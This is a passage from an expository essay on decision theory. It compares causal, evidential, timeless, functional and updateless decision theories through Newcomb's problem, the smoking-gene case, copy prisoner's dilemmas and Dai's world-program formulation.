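| Evidential, updateless | one box | one box | cooperates |
| Causal, updateless | one box | one box | defects |
| Functional, updateless | one box | one box | cooperates |

By "evidential decision theory" and "causal decision theory", philosophers usually mean the updateful versions, while functional decision theory is updateless. Updateless evidential decision theory agrees with functional decision theory on every problem in the table. MacDermott and colleagues think the two diverge only in cases such as the one where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

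Updateless causal theory is the most thorough form of the inner-state view. Moving the intervention from the act to the inner state does not by itself make a theory updateless. In the transparent-boxes problem, Salamon's innards agent sets its circuitry after taking its information into account, so if it saw the million, it would choose circuitry that takes both boxes. With a 99% predictor, people who would do this can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. People who would take only the full box, but would still take the $1,000 when the million is missing, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. To get the larger sum, a chooser must also evaluate her rule as if she had not yet seen what the boxes contain.

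A decision rule also passes the test that the product of two numbers failed. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would, in principle, measure its effects by giving randomly chosen rules to many similar agents, letting them face the problem, and recording what they win. This would be easy with computer programs. But the experimenter installs the rules from outside, before the predictor examines the agents.

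### A gene for smoking

Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain why they ignore the correlation in cases like Cheryl's banana but not in Newcomb's problem. On the inner-state view, the cases differ, and Spohn illustrates the difference with a version of the smoker's story in which smoking is harmless and a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke.

With the same probabilities as in Cheryl's case, a woman who notices the desire in herself has a 65% chance of cancer. She cannot lower it by resisting, because cancer does not depend on what she does. Setting her decision situation would not lower it either, because the gene lies upstream of that too, and the intervention cuts the arrow between them. If she enjoys smoking, she should smoke. The brain-scanning predictor, by contrast, responds to the decision situation, so the prediction lies downstream. On this view the two problems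 differ in their physical structure, and a causal theorist can take one box and smoke under the same rule.

Spohn adds a perverse variant in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. He concludes that a rational person should not smoke and should not even have the desire. This is much harder to accept, because someone who already craves a cigarette cannot get rid of the craving by deciding to abstain. If the craving causes the cancer, abstaining only deprives her of the pleasure of smoking. The conclusion would be more plausible if the intention to smoke caused the cancer, since forming an intention is closer to being under her control. Spohn's node combines beliefs, desires and intentions, but a decider has more control over some of these than others.

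Some evidential theorists reach the same verdict about the gene by a different argument, the tickle defence. If the woman can feel the desire, she already has the evidence that lighting a cigarette would provide, so lighting it does not raise her own estimate of her chance of cancer. Khan (2023) notes in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that critics judged earlier attempts to reconcile evidential and causal decision theory in this way to have failed. Huttegger (2023) revives the idea in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* with an account of how deliberation can break such correlations, though he does not claim that it always can.

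The same defence works against one-boxing. Eells concluded in 1982 that if a chooser can read her own mind as well as the predictor did, her act gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so under the evidential rule she should take both boxes. It therefore matters a great deal to the inner-state view that the chooser sets her state of mind rather than merely discovering it.

### Setting a state or discovering it

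Spohn's graph faces an obvious objection. In the usual story, the chooser first hears about the boxes when she is standing in front of them, after the predictor has examined her. If the node is her state of mind now, it comes too late to affect the prediction, and if it is her state of mind when she was examined, she can no longer set it.

Spohn replies that she may start deliberating only when she sees the boxes but have been committed to one box all along, simply by being rational. Most people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered the question. In the same way, he suggests, deliberation often reveals a decision that someone had already made. He admits that this sounds strange and may be a weak part of his account, but insists that the account has no other weak part.

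The difficulty seems more serious than he allows. The calculation that yields $990,000 assumes an intervention on the chooser's state, but discovering an old commitment is only learning about that state. If deliberation reveals that she was a one-boxer this morning, that is good news about the box, but she did not cause herself to be one. If it reveals the opposite, there is no way in the graph for her to have been different. A theorist who tells her to take one box because it would be better to discover a one-boxing commitment is making the evidential argument.

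The toxin puzzle avoids this problem, because the offer arrives before the scan. The dispute there is over whether anyone can decide in advance. A commenter under *reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* says no, because when the time comes the decider still has to choose whether to follow through, and her earlier decision is only a suggestion from the past. Another points out that a program can easily do it by looking up a stored decision before it calculates a new one. The objector answers that he meant humans. People carry out many unpleasant plans, but they abandon many too. The best reply in the discussion is that if the scanner works, what the person will do at noon is already settled at midnight, whereas the argument against drinking assumes that she will be free to reconsider. Anyone who accepts the scanner has therefore granted Spohn the kind of early decision he needs.

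Spohn has since extended the theory and, according to the University of Konstanz's description of his research project, the agent also decides whether to commit early or wait. In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) proposes a rule for agents who expect their beliefs or desires to change, under which they also judge which of those changes would be favourable. The rule helps someone who has heard about the toxin by evening, but not a chooser whose first chance to think about the boxes comes after the prediction.

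Moving the intervention to an earlier time does not remove the problems with determinism either. Given the past and the laws, neither the decider's inner state nor her act could have been different. Elga's proof applies equally to one who supposes that she is in a hand-raising state and raises her hand as a result.

A causal theorist has another way to get the million that doesn't require control over the past. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines the idea that the chooser may be in a simulation run by the predictor, so her act could cause the predictor to fill the box. If she gives this a probability of one half and cares about what the real chooser wins, taking one box costs her an expected $500 and gains almost $500,000. The act is still the node, but the argument works only if the predictor's simulation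 is so detailed that she cannot tell whether she is in it.

Defenders of the inner state might instead say that the predictor detected a way of reasoning that the chooser had this morning and is still using now. When she works out what it recommends, she also settles what it recommended then. This is an attractive description of what deliberating feels like, but it no longer treats the node as a physical state at a particular time. Her brain this morning and her brain now are two events, and they share the result of the reasoning that both carry out.

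## The view that the output of the abstract computation is a node

The result of a piece of reasoning, like the product of 678 and 987, has no date or location. Yudkowsky gives that result its own node, so a decider who sets it does not change the earlier state of her brain. He presents the node as a way to keep track of uncertainty and denies that it stands for an object in a Platonic realm. His argument begins with the two calculators, an example that involves no choice.

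### Six equations for two machines

The inspector trusts both machines and knows that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, but she has not done the multiplication. Yudkowsky describes her situation with six equations:

- F = f_1(u_1)
- C_M = f_2(F)
- C_N = f_3(F)
- O_P = f_4(u_4)
- O_M = f_5(O_P, C_M)
- O_N = f_6(O_P, C_N)

F is the factory that built both machines, C_M and C_N are the states of the two machines before they run, and O_M and O_N are the numbers that appear on the screens in Mongolia and on Neptune. O_P is the output of the abstract computation 678 × 987. Only F and O_P have error terms, and the two terms are independent, so the graph satisfies the Markov condition. O_P's error term, u_4, is unusual because it represents only the inspector's ignorance of arithmetic, whereas error terms normally represent facts about the world that the model leaves out.

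Now delete O_P. The states of the machines then screen off the two screens from each other, and the graph requires

P(O_M, O_N | C_M, C_N) = P(O_M | C_M, C_N) × P(O_N | C_M, C_N)

The inspector gives each screen a 50% chance of showing 669186. The graph therefore implies a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance that both screens show it and a 50% chance that they disagree. If O_P is added to the graph, both screens copy the same unknown number, so the chance that both show 669186 is 50% and the chance that they disagree is zero.

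A sensible bettor would use the second graph. Yudkowsky considers a ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168. He would not pay ten cents for it, but by the graph without O_P it is worth $25. Another ticket pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168. One of these must happen, whichever number is right, so buying the ticket for $2 guarantees a ten-cent profit. By the graph without O_P, it has a 75% chance of winning and is worth about $1.58, so the inspector would turn it down.

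Nobody observes O_P directly. The inspector can learn its value only from a physical process that depends on it, such as a pocket calculator, her own pencil and paper, or one of the two screens. Once she has learned it, the screens are independent again, and any remaining uncertainty about them is physical, such as whether stray radiation will hit a transistor.

Defenders of purely physical graphs reply that she should finish the multiplication, after which no correlation remains. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since someone who knew every implication of her own beliefs would not need O_P. But people often have to bet before they have finished calculating, and relying on a graph that gives 25% will cost them money. By Halpern and Hitchcock's standard, which covers observations as well as interventions, the graph without O_P does badly for anyone who has not yet finished the multiplication.

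A modeller could still accept the bets without accepting the node, by drawing a dashed arc between the two screens. A dashed arc records that two variables' error terms are correlated for reasons the graph leaves out, so it would allow the 50%. But the simple formula with one factor per variable would no longer hold, and the agreement between the screens would remain unexplained. The arc also isn't a variable that a decider could set, which will matter once the computation is her own.

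### Machines that make mistakes

Faulty machines strengthen the case for a single node. In the 2009 forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines three calculators with small random faults computing 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. An observer would take the displays as evidence about the right answer and use that answer to predict what other machines will show.

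To put numbers on this, suppose that each machine errs independently 10% of the time, that the two candidates were equally likely beforehand, and that a machine that errs shows the wrong candidate. The probability of these three displays is then

- 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the answer is 56,088
- 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if the answer is 56,086

The odds are nine to one, so the majority answer, 56,088, has probability 0.9. A fourth machine shows 56,088 if that is the answer and the machine works, or if it is not the answer and the machine errs, so the probability that it does is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the observer now does the multiplication herself and gets 56,088, that probability rises to 0.9, and she can learn nothing more about the fourth machine from the first three displays, because the output screens them off. Without a node for the output, she would need a dashed arc for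 each of the six pairs of machines.

She would reason in the same way about an object she had weighed on several faulty scales. The comparison also helps with an objection from the physical side. If all four machines repeated the calculation a thousand times, their displays would show no correlation, since each machine errs independently and the right answer never changes. The scales' readings would also show no correlation over repeated weighings of one object, yet nobody objects to a node for the object's mass. However, the object could have been heavier, whereas 123 × 456 could not have been 56,086. The faulty machines therefore give good grounds for treating the output as something to learn about, but not yet as something to set.

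### From calculators to choosers

The argument about bets cannot settle Newcomb's problem by itself, because a bettor only has to observe, whereas a chooser has to suppose that she decides one way and then suppose that she decides the other. Yudkowsky extends the argument to choices with a case in which a decision is the output of a computation that runs twice.

Andy is an uploaded human, whose mind runs as a program on a computer, so other people can copy him exactly. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings and run the copy. The simulated Andy hears a recorded announcement that the boxes are already prepared and a request to choose. The experimenters put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the simulated Andy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recording and chooses.

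Suppose an observer has inspected Andy's program at 7 a.m. but cannot run it in her head. Like the inspector of the calculators, she knows everything about the common physical cause and still expects the two Andys to match. So she adds a node for the output of Andy's reasoning, with one arrow to the simulated choice and another to the real one. If she thinks Andy is 60% likely to take one box, she also thinks the box is 60% likely to hold the million.

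Yudkowsky holds that Andy should use the same graph for himself. He contrasts Andy with Bob, a causal theorist who has watched a thousand games in which the predictor was always right. When Bob sees a stranger take one box, he is confident the stranger will find the million. But on his own turn, he cuts the arrows leading into his act and treats the contents of the box as unrelated to it. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should be a special case.

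Bob can answer that he supposes a different act only to find out what it would cause. Yudkowsky also objects that in Andy's experiment this supposition makes one computation give two different results. The simulated Andy takes both boxes and the real Andy takes one, as if two working calculators gave different answers to the same calculation, 669186 in Mongolia and 669168 on Neptune. Andy too has to suppose an output that his program won't produce, but he doesn't yet know which of the two that is. He can't finish the calculation first, as the inspector could, without making his choice.

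The two sides also propose different tests. A timeless decider, Yudkowsky's term for someone who uses the output node, can test her prediction by trying the other option once and seeing what she gets. Bob prefers a test in which an outside force, unknown to the predictor, pushes the button for him, and he rightly expects that this would not change what is in the box. Both predictions would come true, since they are about different events. The first test is closer to an ordinary choice, because in the second the button moves without Bob's reasoning having led him to push it. However, the predictor can also foresee that a person will try an option out of curiosity.

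A side bet shows how this can cost Bob money. Suppose the opaque box has been full in 63 of the last 100 games, and a third button takes both boxes and also bets $100 at five for one that the opaque box is full. If Bob uses 63% as the probability of a full box while he deliberates, the side bet looks worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so he pushes the third button. The predictor has foreseen that he will take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and he loses the $100. A causal decider can avoid this loss if he knows before he acts that he will take both boxes, because then he expects an empty box. The example therefore shows that Bob needs to forecast his own decision to bet well on its consequences, but it does not refute the causal rule.

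Few predictors run an exact copy of the person they predict. Yudkowsky replies that a short computation can often find the output of a long one. The young Gauss, for example, reportedly got 5050 as the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. For a predictor who is right only 99% of the time, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the output of the chooser's reasoning to the prediction, with a 1% chance of error. He calls this somewhat ad hoc, and he doubts that graphs of this kind are well suited to uncertainty about related mathematical propositions. His worry is reasonable, because the argument from the calculators requires a common node when two processes carry out the same computation but gives no rule for drawing the graph when one merely approximates the other.

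### Conditioning on the start and setting the output

Timeless decision theory, the theory Yudkowsky built on these graphs, evaluates each option in three steps:

1. Condition on the starting state of the computation, which includes the decider's beliefs and desires.
2. Set the output to the option, and cut it off from whatever would normally determine it.
3. Recompute everything downstream of the output, such as the decider's act and the prediction.

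The decider then picks the option with the best result. As a formula, she chooses the action A that maximises

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, U(O) is the value of an outcome, and the boxed arrow stands for "if this were so, that would be so", worked out by the second and third steps. In Andy's case, setting the output to "one box" makes both Andys take one box, so the million is there and the total is $1,000,000. Setting it to "both boxes" leaves $1,000.

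The second step prevents a mistake that a clever agent could easily make. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, another post by Yudkowsky, describes an agent with a numbered list of actions, each worth as many units as its number. The agent finds that action 7 is worth 7 and then considers action 6. It knows that it always picks the best action, so it infers that if it picked action 6, that action would have to be worth at least 7, when it is actually worth 6. The inference would be sound for an outsider who learned that the agent had picked action 6, but it is useless to the agent while it is choosing. Cutting the output off from the calculation that produces it blocks the inference.

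The first step deals with cases like the smoker's gene. Yudkowsky prefers an example with chewing gum, because in real life smoking does cause cancer. A gene makes people want to chew gum and also makes them likely to die of throat abscesses. Gum protects everyone a little:

| | Chews gum | Avoids gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Most people who chew gum have the gene, so a friend would be alarmed to hear that someone had started. But if the decider has noticed her own craving, she conditions on it in the first step and learns nothing more about the gene from her decision. This is the tickle defence again, but Eells's version led to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the chooser's knowledge of her own mind screened off her act from the prediction. A timeless decider's self-knowledge doesn't screen off her act, since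 she can know her starting state completely and still not know what it will lead her to conclude.

For the case where she cannot detect the craving, Yudkowsky draws the gene as a switch that determines which of two computations a person runs when deciding about gum. Carriers run one and everyone else runs the other. The gene therefore has an arrow to the act but none to the output of either computation, just as a calculator's manufacturer can choose which sum it does but not the answer. Setting the output for carriers to "avoid gum" would leave every carrier with the gene and raise their death rate from 89% to 99%, so she should chew gum. An inner-state theorist gives the same advice by cutting the arrow from the gene to the decider's state of mind, which is unnecessary with an output node because the gene has no arrow to it.

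Causal theorists have their own reason to treat Newcomb's problem and the gum problem differently. A causal decider would accept a binding pledge to take one box if someone offered it before the predictor examined her, because the pledge would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would turn down a binding pledge to avoid gum. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the two problems have different structures. This seems right, though it leaves open what she should do when nobody offers her a pledge in time.

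### Subjunctive dependence

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) restated the theory and named the relation that the arrows represent. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. The word "subjunctive" refers to the grammar of "if the output were different, both systems would behave differently". The systems do not need a shared history. If people and aliens on opposite sides of the universe had each discovered arithmetic and built calculators, the machines would still give the same answers.

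Ordinary causal dependence counts as a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, what she writes depends on its output, because she would have written something else if it had shown something else. Coincidental similarity is not dependence. If that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. The smoker's gene likewise does not depend on the decision to smoke, because the gene does not compute what anyone will decide.

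The rule itself looks much like the causal rule:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P is the decider's probabilities, G is her graph, x is what she has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. The expression inside the do() is a node in the graph that stands for the output of the formula itself. A standard technique in the theory of computation lets a program refer to itself in this way without an infinite regress. The program does not need to know the node's value in advance.

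Against a 99% predictor, the rule gives the same expected payoffs as the inner-state node, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. By the end of her reasoning, the decider is almost sure that she will take one box and that the million is there. This doesn't lead her to switch to both boxes, because to evaluate that option she must set the node to "both boxes", which in her graph probably empties the opaque box.

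The formula also differs from the causal rule in its treatment of observations. A causal decider who sees the million in a transparent box conditions on its being there. In functional decision theory, the observation instead determines which node the decider sets. Her graph has one node for what her reasoning outputs when she sees a full box and another for what it outputs when she sees an empty one, and the prediction determines which of them governs her act. When she sees the million, she sets the first node. If she sets it to "both boxes", the predictor would probably have shown her an empty box, so she expects about $11,000. If she sets it to "one box", she expects about $990,000, so she takes only the million and leaves the $1,000.

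Many people find this absurd, since the million is in plain sight and will not vanish. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, neither the causal nor the evidential rule gives her any reason to pay, and if she knows this about herself, she cannot honestly promise to. If the driver is equally accurate about both kinds of hitchhiker, those who will pay lose $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for those who won't.

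The two cases have the same structure, and many people who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the vividness of the money, or a feeling of obligation to the driver, explains the difference. They may be right that these intuitions are unreliable. But someone could also resolve the conflict by keeping the money in both cases, and pointing out the average losses will not persuade her if she thinks rationality concerns the choice in front of her rather than the kind of person who tends to get there. Timeless decision theory also has the hitchhiker pay, because its third step recomputes even the consequences she has already seen. Drescher's complication with pi illustrates the separate problem of how much else should change along with the output.

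Functional decision theory and the evidential rule recommend different actions in a blackmail case. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this.

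An evidential decider who receives the letter pays, because given that the letter has arrived, paying means she has no termites. But if p is the chance of termites, people who would pay lose an average of p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, while people who would refuse lose an average of p × $1,000,000. In the functional decider's graph, the output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites, so she refuses. A causal decider also refuses, since paying cannot remove any termites. The tickle defence does not help the evidential decider, who pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. An evidential decider who follows the updateless version of the rule refuses, because she compares the two policies before the letter arrives.

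### Where the graph comes from

The formula takes the graph G as given. For ordinary causes, Pearl has explained how to work out a graph from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory, and are not sure that Pearl's framework can solve it. They would have liked an operation that takes any mathematical sentence and returns what the world would be like if it were true, but nobody knows how to define one, so they supply the graph by hand.

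How much the worked examples prove depends on how their graphs are drawn. Whoever draws the graph for Newcomb's problem decides whether the prediction lies downstream of the output, and that choice largely determines the formula's answer. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* anticipates the charge that the theory simply assumes the answer it favours. Yudkowsky defends the theory with the calculator example. If a chooser has inspected all the physical causes and still expects her act to match the prediction, the rules for causal graphs require a common cause she has not observed, and the output is the only candidate left.

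That is a strong argument for a common node, at least when the predictor runs the chooser's own program. It is a weaker argument for intervening on the node. The inspector needed a common node to bet well, but she never had to ask what the screens would show if the product were different, and she would have made the same bets if that question had no answer. Intervening on the node also requires the premise that a decider should regard herself as settling the output when she decides. This is plausible, since her deliberation is how her brain arrives at the output, but it is a claim about choice that the calculator example cannot establish.

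Academic philosophers have been slow to accept the theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published the referee report he wrote on the paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round of them. He also says that, presentation aside, he thinks the account is wrong.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a possible copy

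The output node and the inner-state node agree about Newcomb's problem when the predictor reads the chooser's brain. They disagree about copies. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players in separate rooms each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs, with the decider's own first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Decider cooperates | 5 / 5 | 0 / 6 |
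| Decider defects | 6 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Defecting earns the decider one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But the players get 1 each if they both defect and 5 each if they both cooperate.

Suppose the other player runs the same computation as the decider with probability r, and otherwise defects. The output node has an arrow to the decider's act and, with probability r, to the other player's act. If she sets the output to "cooperate", she gets 5 when the other player shares her computation and 0 when he doesn't, so her expected payoff is 5r. If she sets it to "defect", both players defect and she gets 1. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff when r exceeds 0.2. At r = 0.5, for example, her expected payoff is 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

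The threshold does not depend on assuming that other players defect. If those who don't share her computation always cooperate, cooperating gives her 5 and defecting gives her r + 6(1 − r) = 6 − 5r, so cooperating is again better when r exceeds 0.2. In general, cooperating gives her 4 units more than defecting if the other player shares her computation and 1 unit less if he doesn't. The threshold falls as the reward for mutual cooperation grows. Yudkowsky and Soares use the stakes of the earlier dilemma between copies, in which each can take $1,000 or have $1,000,000 sent to the other. With those stakes, cooperating is better when r exceeds 0.1%.

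Using an inner-state node leads to the opposite recommendation. The decider's circuitry has an arrow to her own act, but none to the circuitry of a player in another room. Let c be the probability that the other player cooperates. Setting her own state leaves c unchanged, so a cooperative state is worth 5c and a defecting state is worth 6c + (1 − c) = 1 + 5c. She therefore defects, however sure she is that the other player is her exact copy, and since the copy reasons in the same way, both get 1. The inner-state theorist can point out that every step is sound physics. But the decider has correctly predicted that both players will do the same thing, and one of the two options she compares has them acting differently.

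Nobody has an exact copy, and for human beings r is a guess at how many other people reason similarly enough. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* gives the example of someone deciding whether to vote. She can ask what would happen if she alone stayed at home, or if everyone sufficiently similar to her did. The second answer might make voting worthwhile even if the first does not. Whether it does depends on what counts as "sufficiently similar", and the theory has no agreed criterion for that.

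Even when r has a clear value, following the rule doesn't always make people richer than those around them. Suppose a share r of a large population are functional deciders who cooperate, the rest always defect, and people are paired at random. The cooperators earn 5r on average and the defectors earn 1 + 5r. If higher earners leave more descendants, the cooperators' share will shrink until r reaches 0.2, at which point they too start to defect. But if functional deciders can recognise one another, they can cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else, which earns them 1 + 4r on average, while the others earn 1.

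In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) pits functional deciders against causal and evidential ones in a similar setting, and argues that functional decision theory also does well on classical game theory problems. The arithmetic above suggests that the outcome of any such contest depends heavily on what the players know about one another.

A commenter under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* used the same payoffs in an objection. Someone must submit a program to play against one of two timeless programs. Each timeless program has access to her submission but can't determine whether its opponent is her program or the other timeless one. If she submits a causal program, each timeless program assigns probability one half to its opponent running the same computation as itself. Its expected payoff is then 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so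 it cooperates. Her causal program defects and earns 6, whereas with a timeless program everyone would have cooperated and she would have earned 5. The commenter concluded that even a timeless decider should submit a causal program, and that if she had to play in person for high enough stakes, she should first turn herself into a causal decider.

In his reply, Yudkowsky defends the theory only for a narrower class of problems, in which the payoff depends on the decider's choice and not on the algorithm that produces it. This case falls outside that class because the other programs respond to her algorithm. He also wonders whether the timeless programs might do better to defect against anyone who submits a causal program, so that nobody has a reason to. That would raise the question of which side settles its policy first when each is reasoning about the other's code, which he lists among the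 problems his theory leaves open.

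## The view that no graph is needed

Nobody can derive the graphs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, so one response is to do without them. If a decider can work out what follows from "my program outputs 'one box'", she can compare her options directly, and a graph would only restate her conclusions. Wei Dai took this approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which proposed what later became known as updateless decision theory.

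### The world as a program

Dai asks readers to imagine being a decision algorithm with source code S. It receives a string X, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. If it returns Y, every program that calls S on X receives Y, and anyone who understands such a program can trace what it does next. Dai calls these the computational consequences of the output. The output also has logical consequences beyond these. If a different program S′ always returns the same output as S, or the first bit of that output, then the choice of Y also determines what S′ returns.

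Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, which runs S somewhere inside it. A decision problem written this way is called a world program. Newcomb's problem takes only a few lines, with 1 for "one box" and 2 for "both boxes":

```
def world():
    prediction = S()
    choice = S()
    box = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    return box if choice == 1 else box + 1000
```

The first call to S is the predictor's simulation and the second is the chooser herself. If S outputs 1, the program returns $1,000,000, and if S outputs 2, it returns $1,000, so S should output 1. The program contains no arrows, and the prediction varies with the choice because S appears on both lines.

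A decider is usually unsure which program describes her world, and unsure what her output implies. Dai's rule therefore picks the output Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E_1, E_2, …) × U(E_1, E_2, …)

where E_1 is a complete run of the first program she cares about, E_2 a complete run of the second, and so on. U is the value of those runs taken together, and P_Y is their probability if S returns Y. The probabilities come from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai assumes without saying how it works. For a 99% predictor, a sensible subroutine would reproduce the familiar $990,000 and $11,000.

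The rule has no step in which S discards possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Dai illustrates this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks S for $100. On tails, it pays S $10,000 if it predicts that S would have handed over the $100 on heads. Suppose that S starts with $100 and the predictor is perfect. If S pays, it ends with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way. So S pays even when it knows that the coin has landed heads, because the run with tails still counts in the sum. For the same reason, S takes one box in Drescher's variant with a digit of pi.

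S can still learn in the ordinary sense. In another of Dai's examples, it predicts the colours of balls drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls, and is scored for accuracy. If the first ball is red, its best output for the second draw is a 4/9 chance of red. A Bayesian would give the same probability, but S finds it by choosing the outputs that score best on average over every possible order of the balls.

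The first form of the theory is flawed because S chooses an output only for the input it has received. Suppose two copies of S receive the inputs "1" and "2", and win a prize only if their outputs differ. While the output for "2" is unsettled, S has no reason to prefer one output over another for "1", so the two outputs may well match. In Dai's corrected version, S chooses a complete map from inputs to outputs before it looks at its input. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) states this version formally.

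### Dai and Yudkowsky on the need for a graph

Timeless decision theory needs some way to tell which other computations depend on the decider's output. In the discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher asked why anyone with a general method for mathematical counterfactuals would use it only to find a few arrows in the graph, and then switch to Pearl's procedure, when it could solve the whole problem. Dai later noticed that Yudkowsky had not replied, and wrote that he still didn't see what the extra machinery was for.

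Yudkowsky gave a partial answer. He told Drescher that he wanted "one big graph" for both mathematical and physical facts, if he could get it. He told Dai that his theory splits the work of the mathematical intuition subroutine into two parts. The first is inventing a graph, which he admitted nobody knew how to do. The second is using Pearl's rules to work out what follows from an output, given the graph.

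He thought the rules were needed because supposing something differs from learning it. If a reliable source tells us that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did. If we suppose instead that Oswald had not shot him, we conclude that probably nobody would have. The agent with the numbered actions confuses supposing with learning when it supposes that it picks action 6 and infers that action 6 must be worth at least 7. Yudkowsky conceded that an agent able to simulate everything outside itself would not need a graph. But a computer inside the world can't do that, since even the gravity of its transistors affects its surroundings, and it doesn't know what state the transistors will be in until it has finished computing.

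Dai replied that in his theory the inference about action 6 is harmless and sometimes useful. If a similar agent elsewhere is about to make the same decision, S should predict that this agent will also pick action 6, for the same reasons. After making its prediction, S drops the assumption and calculates the value of the predicted outcome, which is 6 for action 6 and 7 for action 7.

This works when the payoffs are written into the world program. It is less reassuring when S has to estimate them, because assuming that action 6 is best could distort the prediction before S drops the assumption. Dai's theory needs some protection against this distortion, and in the theory's first form only the unexplained subroutine can provide it.

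### Two programs for the same events

Drescher also had an objection to Dai's theory. Writing S on two lines of a program does the same work as drawing two arrows from an output node, and it needs the same justification. His example uses transparent boxes, but the ordinary problem will do. Call the program above P. Let S1 be a constant equal to whatever S in fact outputs, and let P1 be the same program with "prediction = S1" as its first line. Suppose that S in fact outputs 1:

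| | P returns | P1 returns |
|---|---|---|
| S outputs 1, as it does | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| S outputs 2, as we suppose | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The two programs produce the same actual events but differ in what would have happened, so taking one box is better under P and taking both is better under P1. P1 represents the causal theorist's opinion that the prediction matches the choice but would not have changed with it. Drescher thought P was the right program, but he objected that Dai's theory didn't explain why, and so might have presupposed the answer it was meant to find.

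Dai replied that S is a particular piece of code, not a variable that the modeller can place where she likes. A real agent built this way would start with some weight on every possible world program and find out where it was by checking which of them call it with exactly its memories and observations. In a toy problem, we assume that the predictor has already given the agent good enough evidence about the program it is in.

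Another participant answered that the world program belongs to the statement of the problem, so if two translations return different payoffs for some output of S, whoever posed the problem has left something out. Drescher disagreed, arguing that Newcomb's story gives all the physical facts and leaves open only what would follow from a different choice. A decision theory has to determine that, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about it. Drescher seems right, since a theory that needs the answer in the problem statement cannot settle their disagreement.

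Another reply was that P1 describes a different game. If S1 must equal S, a player who chooses S also chooses S1. If the two may differ, the predictor is simulating someone else. This fairly describes a predictor that runs the chooser's own code, but a causal theorist will deny that choosing S also chooses S1, and will say that the reply only asserts it.

Dai's use of logical consequences is a better solution because his theory does not require the world program to call S by name. If S1 is another program, and S can prove that the two always give the same output, then supposing that S outputs 2 means supposing that S1 does too. P1 then returns $1,000, and taking one box returns more in both programs. But if S1 is just the numeral 1, there is no other program that S can prove equivalent to itself, and taking two boxes still returns more in P1. The result therefore depends on what S can infer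 from the program, so the theory needs a definite account of how S makes inferences.

### Searching for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev gave such an account in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), building on work by Dai and by another forum contributor, Vladimir Nesov. The world and the agent are both deterministic programs, and the agent can read the source code of both. It searches through all proofs up to a certain length for theorems of the form

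S() = a → world() = u

and then outputs the a with the largest u. In Newcomb's problem it quickly finds that S() = 1 implies $1,000,000 and that S() = 2 implies $1,000, since both follow from the code of the world program without any look at the agent's own. It outputs 1. In a discussion under the post, Nesov considers a world program that runs two differently written versions of the agent, while the agent knows itself in a third version. The agent never appears in the program in the form it recognises, but if it can prove all three equivalent, it decides as before.

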